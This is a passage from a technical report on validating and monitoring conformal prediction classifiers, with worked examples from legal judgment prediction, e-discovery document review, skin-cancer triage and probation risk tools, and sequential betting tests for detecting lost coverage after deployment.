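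Both studies take the facts of each case from the judgment. Santosh and colleagues point out that judges often don't finalise this text until they know the outcome. The researchers therefore describe the task as retrospective classification and don't recommend using such models in courts. A judge who has decided against an applicant may leave out details that no longer matter, or choose words that suggest the result.

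*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in UK employment tribunals. The data covered 33,158 claims, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination, with summaries that a language model had written from the judgments. The prompt was designed to keep the outcome out of the summaries, but at least one of two legal experts found clues to it in 25.6% of the 1,128 test claims. The prediction models did better on those claims.

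The researchers also used a language model to pick out phrases that might reveal the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". It chose 200 of the 5,000 three-word phrases that their prediction model used. A model trained on those 200 alone outperformed law PhD students who specialised in employment law and had read the same summaries. When the researchers removed the phrases and retrained the full prediction model, it performed almost as well. They conclude that useful information remains, which is plausible, but other clues to the outcome may remain too. In a check of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time on which ones revealed the outcome.

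Masha Medvedeva and colleagues ran the more direct test in 2021, using documents written before the European Court's judgments, and performance fell. Watson and colleagues note that these documents may also lack information the court later relied on, so the loss of clues to the outcome may explain only part of the drop.

The timing of the text can break the exchangeability that conformal coverage guarantees require. If the calibration cases contain facts a judge wrote after the decision, and the new case is a complaint a lawyer has just drafted, they come from different populations. Saka's coverage figures therefore don't apply to pending complaints. A law firm would have to calibrate on documents as they stood before each decision, and few researchers have access to these.

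### Searching documents for litigation

Document review in civil litigation avoids most of these difficulties. In the United States and England, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents it holds, often from among millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, lawyers label some documents and a classifier ranks the rest. Early systems trained the classifier once, on an initial batch. In continuous active learning, lawyers read the highest-ranked documents, the classifier learns from their decisions and ranks the remainder again, and the process repeats until new batches contain almost no relevant documents.

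The main measure of success is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. Lawyers can estimate it with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents the system would discard. Suppose a review of a million emails finds 40,000 relevant ones and leaves 900,000 unread. If 15 of 3,000 randomly chosen unread emails are relevant, about 4,500 of the unread emails are relevant, and recall is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 84% to 94%. If the review had found only 1,000 relevant emails, the same test result would put recall at about 18%.

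Lawyers can also use conformal risk control to set the cut-off before the review. If they label a random sample that contains 199 relevant emails and choose the strictest cut-off that misses no more than 19 of them, expected recall is at least 90%. If 4% of the emails are relevant, they need to label about 5,000 emails to find 199 relevant ones.

The guarantee is stronger in document review than in a bail hearing because the lawyers already have the whole collection. A random calibration sample is exchangeable with the rest of the documents, so the team doesn't have to assume that future cases will resemble past ones. Selective labels aren't a problem either, because a lawyer can read any document. The guarantee weakens if new emails arrive after calibration, or if the team keeps testing and stops at the first good result. Lawyers also disagree about relevance, so recall depends on whose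 labels the team uses.

Courts have accepted this kind of evidence. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved computer-assisted review of about three million emails and noted that the rules of civil procedure don't require perfection. The plan included checking a random sample of 2,399 discarded emails. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck wrote that courts now allowed a party to use the technique if it wished, and in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016) he declined to force it on a party that preferred keyword searches. The High Court in London approved predictive coding in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016). The courts judged searches by whether they were reasonable and proportionate, and set no minimum recall for all cases.

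A sample of that size still leaves considerable uncertainty. If the 2,399 emails came from a discarded pile of three million and 1% of them were relevant, the estimate would be 30,000 missed emails, give or take 12,000. Recall also counts every relevant document equally, so a search with 90% recall can miss the one email that proves fraud. Lawyers can reduce this risk with targeted searches for particular people and dates.

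### The duty to decide each person's case

A litigant can accept that the other side's search will miss some emails if the method is sound. A defendant facing jail is owed more, because the judge must decide on reasons that apply to that defendant, and a low error rate among other people isn't one. Kuchibhotla and Berk acknowledge this limit in their account of group guarantees: "Nothing specific is offered about a single offender."

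American courts have upheld this distinction when it hurt defendants. Berk and colleagues cite *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Black man's death sentence. Statistics suggested that Georgia's death penalty had a racially unequal effect, but the Court required evidence of deliberate bias in his own case. By the same reasoning, statistics about a group seem insufficient grounds for jailing one of its members.

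Defenders of risk tools can reply that judges generalise too. A judge who refuses bail because of three earlier convictions is relying on what people with similar records have done, usually without measuring how often that reasoning fails. The law also tolerates some mistakes, since no standard of proof short of certainty can prevent them all. A tool could be fairer than a judge because its error rate is known.

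This is a good argument for measuring judges' errors, but it doesn't justify using a prediction set as a reason for a decision. A defendant can dispute the three convictions, or explain that they date from a period of addiction that has ended. A prediction set's threshold comes from other people's scores, so the defendant can't challenge it with facts about their own life. For the person on probation with probabilities of 0.60, 0.24 and 0.15, raising coverage from 70% to 95% added "nonviolent arrest" to the set, although nothing about that person had changed.

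The objection is weaker when a forecast can only reduce the burden on someone, as with the lighter supervision tested in the probation trial. Even there, the department used the savings to supervise people with a forecast of rearrest more closely. In the later data, 42% of the people with a forecast of either kind of arrest had none within two years. An officer who imposes home detention or GPS monitoring on someone with such a forecast should therefore be able to justify it by that person's own conduct and circumstances, without relying on the forecast.

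## What should be tested before deployment?

Few classifiers undergo a randomized trial like the one behind the probation department's lighter supervision. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) searched nine leading medical informatics journals and found 6,459 articles on machine learning from 2010 to 2023. Only 3.7% mentioned external validation (testing a model on data from another setting), and only one article combined it with a measure of uncertainty. The true figures are probably higher, because the search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords and missed work on conformal prediction such as the 2021 validation of COMPOSER.

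*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends six stages for medical AI: tests on old data, tests at other hospitals, a silent run in the clinic, early use by clinicians, a randomized trial, and monitoring afterwards. No single source adapts stages like these to prediction sets, and guidance for legal classifiers is even harder to find. The following sequence combines the clinical guidance with the statistics of conformal prediction.

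1. Define the intended use and the tolerable harm, so that nobody can pick a lenient limit after seeing the results.
2. Fix the reference standard, because the guarantee applies only to the recorded labels.
3. Collect consecutive local cases, because selected collections tend to leave out difficult ones.
4. Separate calibration cases from test cases by patient and by date, because related cases make a system look better than it is.
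5. Report coverage by class, group and site, along with set sizes, the event-release rate and the review load, because average coverage can hide dangerous errors.
6. Run the system silently beside normal care or casework, to find faults while nobody depends on it.
7. Study people using the system, because their decisions determine the harm.

### Intended use and tolerable harm

According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, developers should first define who receives the output, when the model runs, what information it has by then, what action follows and how staff handle errors. A conformal system needs an action for every possible prediction set, including an empty one. A skin clinic might offer routine follow-up when the set contains only harmless growths, and a dermatologist appointment in all other cases.

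The clinic then sets a limit on the event-release rate, for example 1% of melanomas. It also needs a limit on the review load, because a system that sends everyone to a dermatologist would release no melanomas but save no work. It is useful to compare both limits with current practice. If the clinic's doctors now miss 3% of melanomas, a limit of 1% would be an improvement, but if they miss 0.5%, it would permit twice as many misses.

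### The reference standard and expert disagreement

Under STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, researchers should describe their reference standard, justify the choice and state whether the people applying it knew the AI's output. A pathologist who has seen "melanoma" on the screen may be more inclined to diagnose it, which would inflate coverage. Where no definitive test exists, researchers often rely on a panel of experts. *The LEADING guideline* says that existing reporting standards don't fully cover panels that combine several sources of information. A hospital should therefore record how many experts judged each case, what they saw and how they settled disagreements.

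*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* shows how much experts can disagree. The images came from 301 cervical smears collected at a hospital in rural Kenya. Four experts labelled each of the 438 test images, and the researchers sorted the labels into four classes: normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion and artefact. The experts' agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

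The researchers treated the majority vote as the true label. At α = 0.05, they tried three conformal methods on three models, and the prediction sets contained that label for 89% to 98% of images. Only 18% to 34% of images had a set that exactly matched the labels the four experts had given. On average, no expert had chosen 18% to 37% of the labels in a set, and the sets left out 21% to 32% of the labels that at least one expert had chosen.

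Exact matching is a strict test, because the method aims only to include the majority label, and an expert who disagrees with three colleagues may be wrong. Extra labels waste a doctor's time, but omitted labels are more worrying, because the lone expert may have been right about a high-grade lesion.

A hospital can check how much its results depend on disputed cases by computing the event-release rate twice. Suppose majority votes identify 300 sick patients and the system releases none of them. At least one expert suspects the disease in another 60 patients, and the system releases 15 of these. The rate is 0% by the first count and 15/360, or 4.2%, by the second. If its limit is 1%, the hospital should settle the disputed cases with a biopsy or longer follow-up before it relies on the result.

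### Local cases and separate samples

A consecutive series includes every eligible patient who arrives during the test period, even those with blurred images or incomplete records. The cervical study used an easier set of images. A model selected up to 24 images per smear, favouring those it was most confident about, and the researchers then removed 1,206 of the 7,119 images because no two experts agreed on their label. A clinic can't discard its ambiguous cases, so results there could be worse.

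All images from one patient should stay in the same part of the data. The cervical smear researchers write that no smear appeared in more than one of their training, calibration and test sets. Yet they split the images for each of the four labels between training and calibration in a 70/30 ratio, to within a single image, which is very hard to do without splitting smears. If images from one smear were in both sets, the threshold would be too low, as it is when a developer calibrates on training cases.

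That would help explain why ordinary conformal prediction, one of the three methods, fell short of its target coverage at every level. Its coverage was 89% to 93% against a target of 95%, and 68% to 71% against a target of 80%. The difference in case mix may also have contributed, since high-grade lesions made up 9% of the test images but only 4% of the calibration images.

Splitting by date means, for example, calibrating on patients from January to June and testing on those from July to December. A random split makes the two halves exchangeable, so coverage looks right even if the patient population is changing. Random splits are still useful for finding programming errors. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend at least 100 of them, and the average coverage across them should be close to the target.

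A company that sells a classifier with a fixed threshold also needs to test it at hospitals that played no part in its development. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) tests predictions of death this way, using different hospitals for training, choosing patient groups, calibration and testing. It repeats the process with 28 different assignments of hospitals or care units to these roles, but the assignments overlap, so they aren't independent replications.

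### Luck in the calibration sample

Two hospitals with identical patients and the same model would still get different thresholds, because each calibrates on a different sample. If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, the coverage a hospital gets from one sample of n cases follows a known distribution,

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

and the brackets mean "round down". A Beta distribution describes a random quantity between 0 and 1. This one has an average of at least 1 − α, as the coverage guarantee requires, but it can be very wide.

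With ten cases and α = 0.10, l is 1 and the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores fall among the lowest 85% of scores in the population. The chance of this is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise nine types of tissue in colon images and calibrated it repeatedly on small samples. With ten images, coverage was below 85% in 19% of the calibrations, close to the calculated figure.

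The formula gives these results for a 90% target:

| Calibration cases | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Range containing 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 69% to 99.7% |
| 50 | 11% | 81% to 97% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 86% to 94% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 88% to 92% |

Kladny and colleagues share Gammerman and Vovk's objection that the average guarantee assumes repeated calibration on fresh data. But their claim that guarantees for a single calibration set are informative only when the set is very large seems too pessimistic. The formula in their paper gives 98.5% confidence that coverage is at least 85% with 200 calibration cases.

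*Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) suggests 1,000 calibration cases as a rule of thumb at α = 0.10, as do Angelopoulos and Bates. The rule applies to each threshold separately. If a clinic has 1,000 calibration cases but only 50 are melanomas, a separate threshold for melanoma is based on those 50 and has the uncertainty shown in the second row of the table. Stricter error levels also need more cases. At α = 0.01, the actual error rate can range from about 0.5% to 1.7% even with 1,000 cases.

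A hospital can protect itself against an unlucky calibration sample by calibrating at a stricter level, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook. With 200 cases and a 90% target, the ordinary threshold is the 181st-lowest score. Using the 188th instead gives about 97% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, but makes the prediction sets larger. This calculation requires the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable.

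### What to report

Measured coverage varies by chance. With 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 test cases and a 90% target, its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points. A result below roughly 87% suggests a fault in the code or a change in the patients.

The validation report should give coverage separately for each class, group and site, with confidence intervals. Angelopoulos and Bates also recommend computing coverage for each set size, which would show a doctor how often single-label sets are wrong. In the cervical study, the ordinary method produced empty sets at the more lenient error levels, so the lowest coverage for any set size was sometimes zero.

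Tests should report set sizes and review load alongside coverage, because even a broken model can meet its coverage target. The event-release rate must be calculated using all sick patients, including those the system marks "indeterminate". Suppose a system, like COMPOSER, marks some patients indeterminate without alerting anyone. If it flags 58 of 100 sick patients, releases two and marks 40 indeterminate, leaving out those 40 would raise its reported detection rate from 58% to 97%.

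Researchers who follow STARD-AI should explain how they handled such indeterminate results. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) developed the guideline with over 240 clinicians, researchers and other stakeholders, adding or changing 18 items in an older one. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes guidelines for other kinds of study: TRIPOD+AI for prediction models, DECIDE-AI for small early studies with clinicians, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for trial reports.

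These guidelines make a study easier to judge, but they don't set a pass mark. Researchers can also leave items unanswered. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the entries for sample size and bias assessment are blank. None of the items mentions prediction sets, so the hospital itself has to ask for class coverage and set sizes.

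### How many sick patients the test needs

As in the earlier hemorrhage example, if a test includes 299 sick patients and none is released, it supports an event-release rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. If 5% of patients are sick, 6,000 consecutive patients would include 300 sick patients on average, but nearly half of samples that size would include fewer than 299. A hospital that wants a 95% chance of finding at least 299 should plan for about 6,550 patients.

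A good system can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, it will still release at least one of the 299 patients 45% of the time. A test that allows a few releases is fairer to good systems but takes longer:

| Releases allowed | Sick patients needed | Consecutive patients at 5% prevalence | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 6,000 | 55% |
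| 1 | 473 | 9,500 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 12,600 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 15,500 | 93% |

The hospital has to choose a row before the test begins. If it starts with the first row and switches to the second after seeing one release, the chance of approving a system with a true rate of 1% rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Even a large test can leave the event-release rate uncertain in small groups. If only 30 of the sick patients have dark skin and the system releases none of them, the rate in that group could still be as high as 9.5%. The review load is much easier to measure, since a test with 6,000 patients estimates it to within about 1.3 percentage points.

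### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on new patients in silent mode, as COMPOSER did before its launch. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. On images held back from the original data, the model ranked a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't 90% of the time. In the silent trial, this fell to 50%, no better than chance, and the model classified all 523 kidneys as needing surgery.

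The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and had more obstructed kidneys on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the figure only to 51%. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the figure rose to 85%. They then retrained the model with the new data and ran a second silent trial, in which it reached 91%.

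In a conformal version of this model, recalibrating on the PNG files could have hidden the fault. Coverage would have looked normal, and the only signs that the model no longer worked would have been larger prediction sets and more cases to review.

Kwong and colleagues also checked the final model by sex, ultrasound machine and postal code. The model detected over 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group. It detected all six in girls, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as 39%.

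Testing before deployment varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported standard accuracy measures, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against verified diagnoses in the clinic.

That check matters especially for a system that will release patients. During a silent trial, the patients it would have released still receive normal care, so doctors can find many of its mistakes without anyone being harmed. Normal care misses some disease, so the hospital should also give the reference test to a random sample of these patients. Suppose the system would have released 3,000 patients, and doctors found cancer in three of them. If the reference test finds one more cancer in a random sample of 300 of the others, there may be about ten that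 doctors missed among all 3,000.

The silent period is also a good time for stress tests. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* suggests difficult inputs, such as images severely distorted by metal implants. The cervical researchers ran two such tests, adding noise to their images and showing the models bone marrow cells. Only one of the three models produced larger prediction sets for the noisy images, and only one, a different model, did so for the bone marrow cells. A hospital therefore can't rely on large prediction sets to identify unsuitable images.

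A probation department can also run a classifier silently while officers supervise people as usual. Within weeks, the department would learn how often records are incomplete and how many people would qualify for lighter supervision. Outcomes take two years to observe, and even then the department would not learn how people in jail would have behaved on probation.

### Testing people and the system together

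*Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* argues that a tool's success in practice depends on evaluations in which people respond to it. For a conformal system, such an evaluation should compare reviewers' final decisions with and without prediction sets, at normal workload, and measure how often reviewers choose the correct label when the set omits it.

A system can meet its own error limit without making anyone safer. Suppose it clears 1% of sick patients without review and reviewers miss 4% of the rest, so about 5% are missed in total. If doctors working without the system also miss 5%, the system may save time but does not reduce the share of sick patients missed.

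A randomized trial can then show whether patients do better, but such evidence is rare. By December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized 1,357 AI medical devices. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

### Acceptance criteria

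The criteria below are a synthesis, given as examples for a skin clinic and a probation department. Each institution would have to justify its own numbers.

| | Skin-cancer triage | Lighter supervision on probation |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Routine follow-up if the set contains only harmless growths, a dermatologist otherwise | Lighter supervision if the set contains only "no arrest", no change otherwise |
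| Reference standard | Biopsy, or a year of follow-up for lesions without one | Arrests within two years, which the department must not describe as offences |
| Test cases | Consecutive patients, later than the calibration cases | Everyone starting probation in the latest period with two-year outcomes |
| Limit on harm | At most two releases among 628 melanomas | No meaningful rise in violent arrests in a randomized trial |
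| Workload | Dermatologists see at most 60% of patients | Enough people qualify to free officers' time |
| Groups | Results by skin type, with ordinary review for types with too few melanomas to test | Arrest rates and share who qualify, by ethnicity and neighbourhood |
| People | Doctors miss no more melanomas with the system than without it | Officers can refuse lighter supervision and record why |

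A 1% limit on releases would be unrealistic for the probation department. In Kuchibhotla and Berk's data, about 15% of the people whom police later arrested for violence had a forecast of "no arrest". Police would have arrested some of them under ordinary supervision too, so the department needs to know whether lighter supervision increases violence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in violent arrests from 3% to 4% among people forecast "no arrest", a trial would need about 5,300 people in each arm, far more than the 1,559 in the entire earlier trial.

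An inconclusive safety result should stop deployment. If a clinic finds that one of 200 melanomas was released, the observed rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could easily be above 1%. The clinic should also stop if coverage on the latest cases is lower than chance can explain, or if a serious disease has too few calibration cases for its own threshold. It should also stop if staff can't handle the review load, since managers would then be tempted to loosen the threshold after launch. In probation, the department should stop if the trial can't rule out a meaningful rise in violence, or if managers plan to use the other sets to justify stricter supervision.

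A team can correct a fault and test again, but it needs new test cases, as in the second kidney trial. Otherwise the team may only have adapted the system to the cases it failed on. At 5% prevalence, each new attempt to verify a 1% limit requires at least 6,000 more patients, so it helps to look for simple faults, such as a wrong file format, in a short silent run first.

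## How can lost coverage be detected after deployment?

A hospital can measure coverage after deployment only for patients whose true label it learns. In the earlier example, the system released 560 of 1,000 patients, and 45 of its 50 errors were releases of sick patients. If the hospital learns the true labels of only the other 440, it finds five errors and measures 98.9% coverage, although the true coverage is 95%. The measurement would hardly change if the system released twice as many sick patients.

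Few AI products come with a plan for finding such errors. One review found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring in radiology often depends on informal feedback, retrospective audits and incident reports.

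### Labels that arrive late or change

Some labels take a long time to arrive, and errors can be confirmed sooner than correct predictions. If a probation tool predicts arrests within two years, an arrest in the first month shows that a set containing only "no arrest" was wrong, but confirming that such a set was correct takes the full two years. A department that counted outcomes as they came in would at first see almost nothing but errors. It should wait until it knows the outcomes of everyone who started probation in the same month.

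Acting on a prediction set can also change the outcome. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) uses the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it predicts a return for 200 patients, of whom 160 would return without extra help. Follow-up care prevents 60 of those returns, so 100 patients come back. The predictions now appear correct for 50% of these patients instead of 80%, and a monitoring system could raise an alarm over a drop that the care caused.

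Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, monitor only untreated patients, comparing those with the same predicted risk over time. The overall error rate among untreated patients would be misleading, because most have a low predicted risk and the mix changes as doctors learn to trust the model. The comparison works if the decision to treat depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or if the bias from unrecorded influences stays constant. It also needs untreated patients at every level of risk, but few high-risk patients go untreated when doctors trust the model completely. When the researchers applied the method to a calculator for nausea after surgery, it raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic about a version that was never updated, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

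A hospital could leave a random group of patients untreated and observe their outcomes, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethics and regulation can rule this out.

### Random audits of released cases

The hospital can give a random sample of released patients more care than the system recommends, which raises fewer ethical problems. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that AI has reported as normal without a radiologist. Departments usually check quality by looking for discrepancies in radiologists' reports, which they can't do if no radiologist has read the image. Nash and colleagues don't expect incident reports to be enough, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

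The selection has to be random because doctors who choose cases will pick ones that look suspicious. The audit should also use the same reference standard as the validation, and the reader shouldn't see the prediction set first. If the hospital audits 5% of releases, each error it finds represents about 20 errors among all releases.

Labels take less work to obtain when they come from routine reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with the AI's predictions. Such labels repeat the radiologists' mistakes, which caused the head CT system at Massachusetts General Hospital to miss its target. They are also unavailable for images that nobody has read.

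Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine computer-generated labels with a few verified ones. Suppose that, judged by the computer-generated labels, the sets miss 6% of 5,000 unaudited cases. In 200 audited cases, the miss rate is 7% by the computer-generated labels but 10% by the verified ones. Adding this difference of 3 percentage points to the 6% gives a corrected estimate of 9% for all cases. The method's limit on false alarms holds however bad the computer-generated labels are, although bad labels won't speed up detection. The researchers tested it on image classification, language models and telecommunications, so its value in a hospital is still unknown.

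### A test that allows a look after every case

Hospitals will want to check their results regularly, but ordinary statistical tests assume that the data are analyzed only once, at a fixed sample size. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is repeated on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Sequential tests avoid this problem, and one way to understand them is as a series of bets. Suppose a system should miss the true label in 5% of cases. A gambler who suspects that the rate has risen to 10% starts with $1 and stakes everything on each labelled case. A miss multiplies the money by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and a hit multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. If the miss rate is still 5%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

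0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1.

Ville's inequality says that in a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%. The hospital can therefore check its balance after every case and raise an alarm if it reaches $100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

If the miss rate has in fact risen to 10%, the natural logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows by an average of

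0.10 × ln 2 + 0.90 × ln 0.947 = 0.021

per case. No other fair bet on misses grows faster. Reaching $100 takes a gain of ln 100 = 4.6, so the alarm comes after about 220 labelled cases on average. The delay varies a lot, and more than one time in ten it exceeds 400 cases. Larger losses of coverage are much easier to detect:

| New miss rate | Average gain in log wealth per case | Average number of labelled cases before an alarm |
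|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0010 | 4,600 |
| 7% | 0.0038 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 0.021 | 220 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 33 |

The true averages are up to about 10% higher, because the wealth usually overshoots $100. About five labelled patients would have been enough to detect the lost coverage in the Boston kidney data, where systems with a 10% error allowance missed at least 75% of labels.

These figures assume that the gambler guesses the new miss rate correctly. A hospital that doesn't know the rate can split the $1 equally among ten bets, each suited to a different rate. If one of those rates is right, the bet on it starts with 10 cents instead of $1, which delays the alarm in the 220-case example by at most about 110 cases.

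### Conformal test martingales

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses conformal test martingales. A martingale represents a gambler's wealth in a fair game, and here the gambler bets against exchangeability. For each new labelled case, the method computes a p-value, which is the share of all cases so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier p-values were.

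One bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, where p is the case's p-value. A strange case with a p-value of 0.02 gives a multiplier of 1.48, while an ordinary case with a p-value of 0.80 gives 0.70. A second bet does the reverse, and a third leaves the money unchanged. The gambler starts with a third of the money on each bet and, before every case, redistributes 1% of the total equally among the three.

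The earlier bet on misses is a special case, since a 95% prediction set misses the true label when that label's p-value is 5% or lower. The 1% limit on false alarms holds exactly if every labelled case joins the group used to compute later p-values. With a fixed threshold, an unlucky calibration sample could make the true miss rate 6% from the start, and the bet would not be fair.

Vovk and colleagues tested the method by training models to rate white wines and then switching to red ones. With an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay for scores based on prediction error ranged from 55 to 720 wines, depending on the model and the score.

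The gambler in the earlier example slowly loses money while the miss rate stays at 5%. After 1,000 cases, the gambler would typically have less than a millionth of a dollar, and after a change it would take about 800 cases just to get back to $1. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure solves this by starting a new gambler with $1 before every case and adding up all their wealth. Its guarantee is weaker, because it covers only the average time to a false alarm, which is at least 10,000 cases when the alarm is set at $10,000. But if the miss rate rises to 10%, the average delay before the alarm is at most about 480 cases, however long the system had worked well.

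False alarms can become more frequent if the scores depend on one another, as *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes for forecasting models. Several images of one patient could have the same effect in a hospital, so counting each patient once is safer.

### Harmful and harmless changes

A conformal test martingale can raise an alarm about a harmless change, such as an influx of patients who are easy to diagnose. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, instead test whether the miss rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They compute an upper confidence bound on the miss rate before deployment. After deployment, they keep updating a lower bound on the current miss rate, which stays valid however often it is checked. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. They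 tested this on prediction sets for photographs, with a 90% coverage target and a tolerance of five percentage points. They added artificial fog at three strengths, and only the heaviest consistently triggered an alarm.

A tolerance slows detection. If a hospital accepts miss rates up to 7%, even the best bet takes about 750 cases to detect a rise to 10%. The method also tracks the average since deployment, so a long good record can hide a later problem. After 5,000 cases with a 5% miss rate, a rate of 10% would have to last for over 3,300 cases before the average passed 7%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that avoids this by starting a new test at every point in time.

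Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to keep the speed of a martingale while avoiding alarms about harmless changes. When the mix of inputs changes, they give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, as in the correction for covariate shift. The main martingale then bets that this correction will fail, and a second one looks only at the inputs. Comparing the two helps to identify the cause:

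| Main martingale | Martingale for inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Alarm | The inputs changed, but the weights corrected for it |
| Alarm | Alarm | The new inputs are too unfamiliar for the weights to work |
| Alarm | No alarm | The relation between inputs and labels changed |

On data about medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, martingales detected changes in the relation between inputs and labels after an average of 115 to 192 labelled cases. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 475 to 813 with the same 1% limit on false alarms. The models predicted numbers, so delays for a diagnostic classifier could be quite different. In a later version of the paper, Prinster and colleagues added an assumption that the main theorem needs, that a shift doesn't depend on the order of earlier cases, but this correction doesn't affect the experiments.

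### Coverage by class and group

Average coverage can hide a loss of coverage for a rare disease. Suppose 3% of patients have melanoma and coverage among them falls from 95% to 60%. The overall miss rate rises only from 5% to about 6%, and the best betting test run on all patients needs about 4,200 patients to raise an alarm. A separate betting test run only on melanoma patients needs about ten of them, and a clinic would see that many among about 330 patients.

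With 20 separate tests, each with a 1% limit, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 20%. Raising each alarm threshold from $100 to $2,000 restores the overall limit of 1%, and in the earlier example it lengthens the delay only from 220 cases to about 370. The lack of labelled cases in small groups is a bigger obstacle. A hospital can audit a larger share of patients in those groups, provided it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates overall coverage.

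### From cases to weeks

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report how often the Mayo Clinic runs 17 radiology algorithms. The busiest, which measures body composition on CT scans, runs 8,158 times a week, and one that measures the liver and spleen runs 451 times. These algorithms don't make diagnoses, but their volumes show how long a conformal classifier in a similar service would take to collect 220 labels:

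| Scans per week | Share verified | 220 patients of any kind | 220 patients with a disease that 5% have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,158 | All | 5 hours | 4 days |
| 8,158 | 5% | 4 days | 11 weeks |
| 451 | All | 3 to 4 days | 10 weeks |
| 451 | 5% | 10 weeks | Almost 4 years |

Any delay in the labels themselves, such as the wait for a biopsy result, comes on top.

Errors among released patients are rarer and take longer to detect. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which AI set up for autonomous reporting detected over 99% of abnormal chest X-rays but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones. Suppose a service takes 1,000 X-rays a week, 300 of them abnormal, and its system detects 99% of the abnormal ones and clears half of the normal ones. It releases 353 X-rays a week, of which three are abnormal. If detection falls to 97%, the number of abnormal X-rays released rises to nine a week. A service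 that audits a tenth of its releases would take 12 weeks to audit the 430 or so X-rays needed to detect this fall. By then the system would have released over 100 abnormal X-rays, about 70 more than if detection had stayed at 99%.

The probation department that Kuchibhotla and Berk studied took on about 20,500 people a year. It would collect 220 outcomes in four days, but could not start until two years after the change. In the meantime it would assess about 41,000 more people, and the sets would miss the outcome for 4,100 of them instead of 2,050. The department could get an earlier warning by comparing arrests in the first three months with those of previous years, though a change in policing would also affect the number of arrests.

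### Signals that need no labels

A hospital can watch several other signals while it waits for labels.

| Signal | What a change can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Set size | A less certain model | Confident mistakes |
| Empty or indeterminate results | Unfamiliar or ambiguous cases | Unfamiliar cases that still get a high probability |
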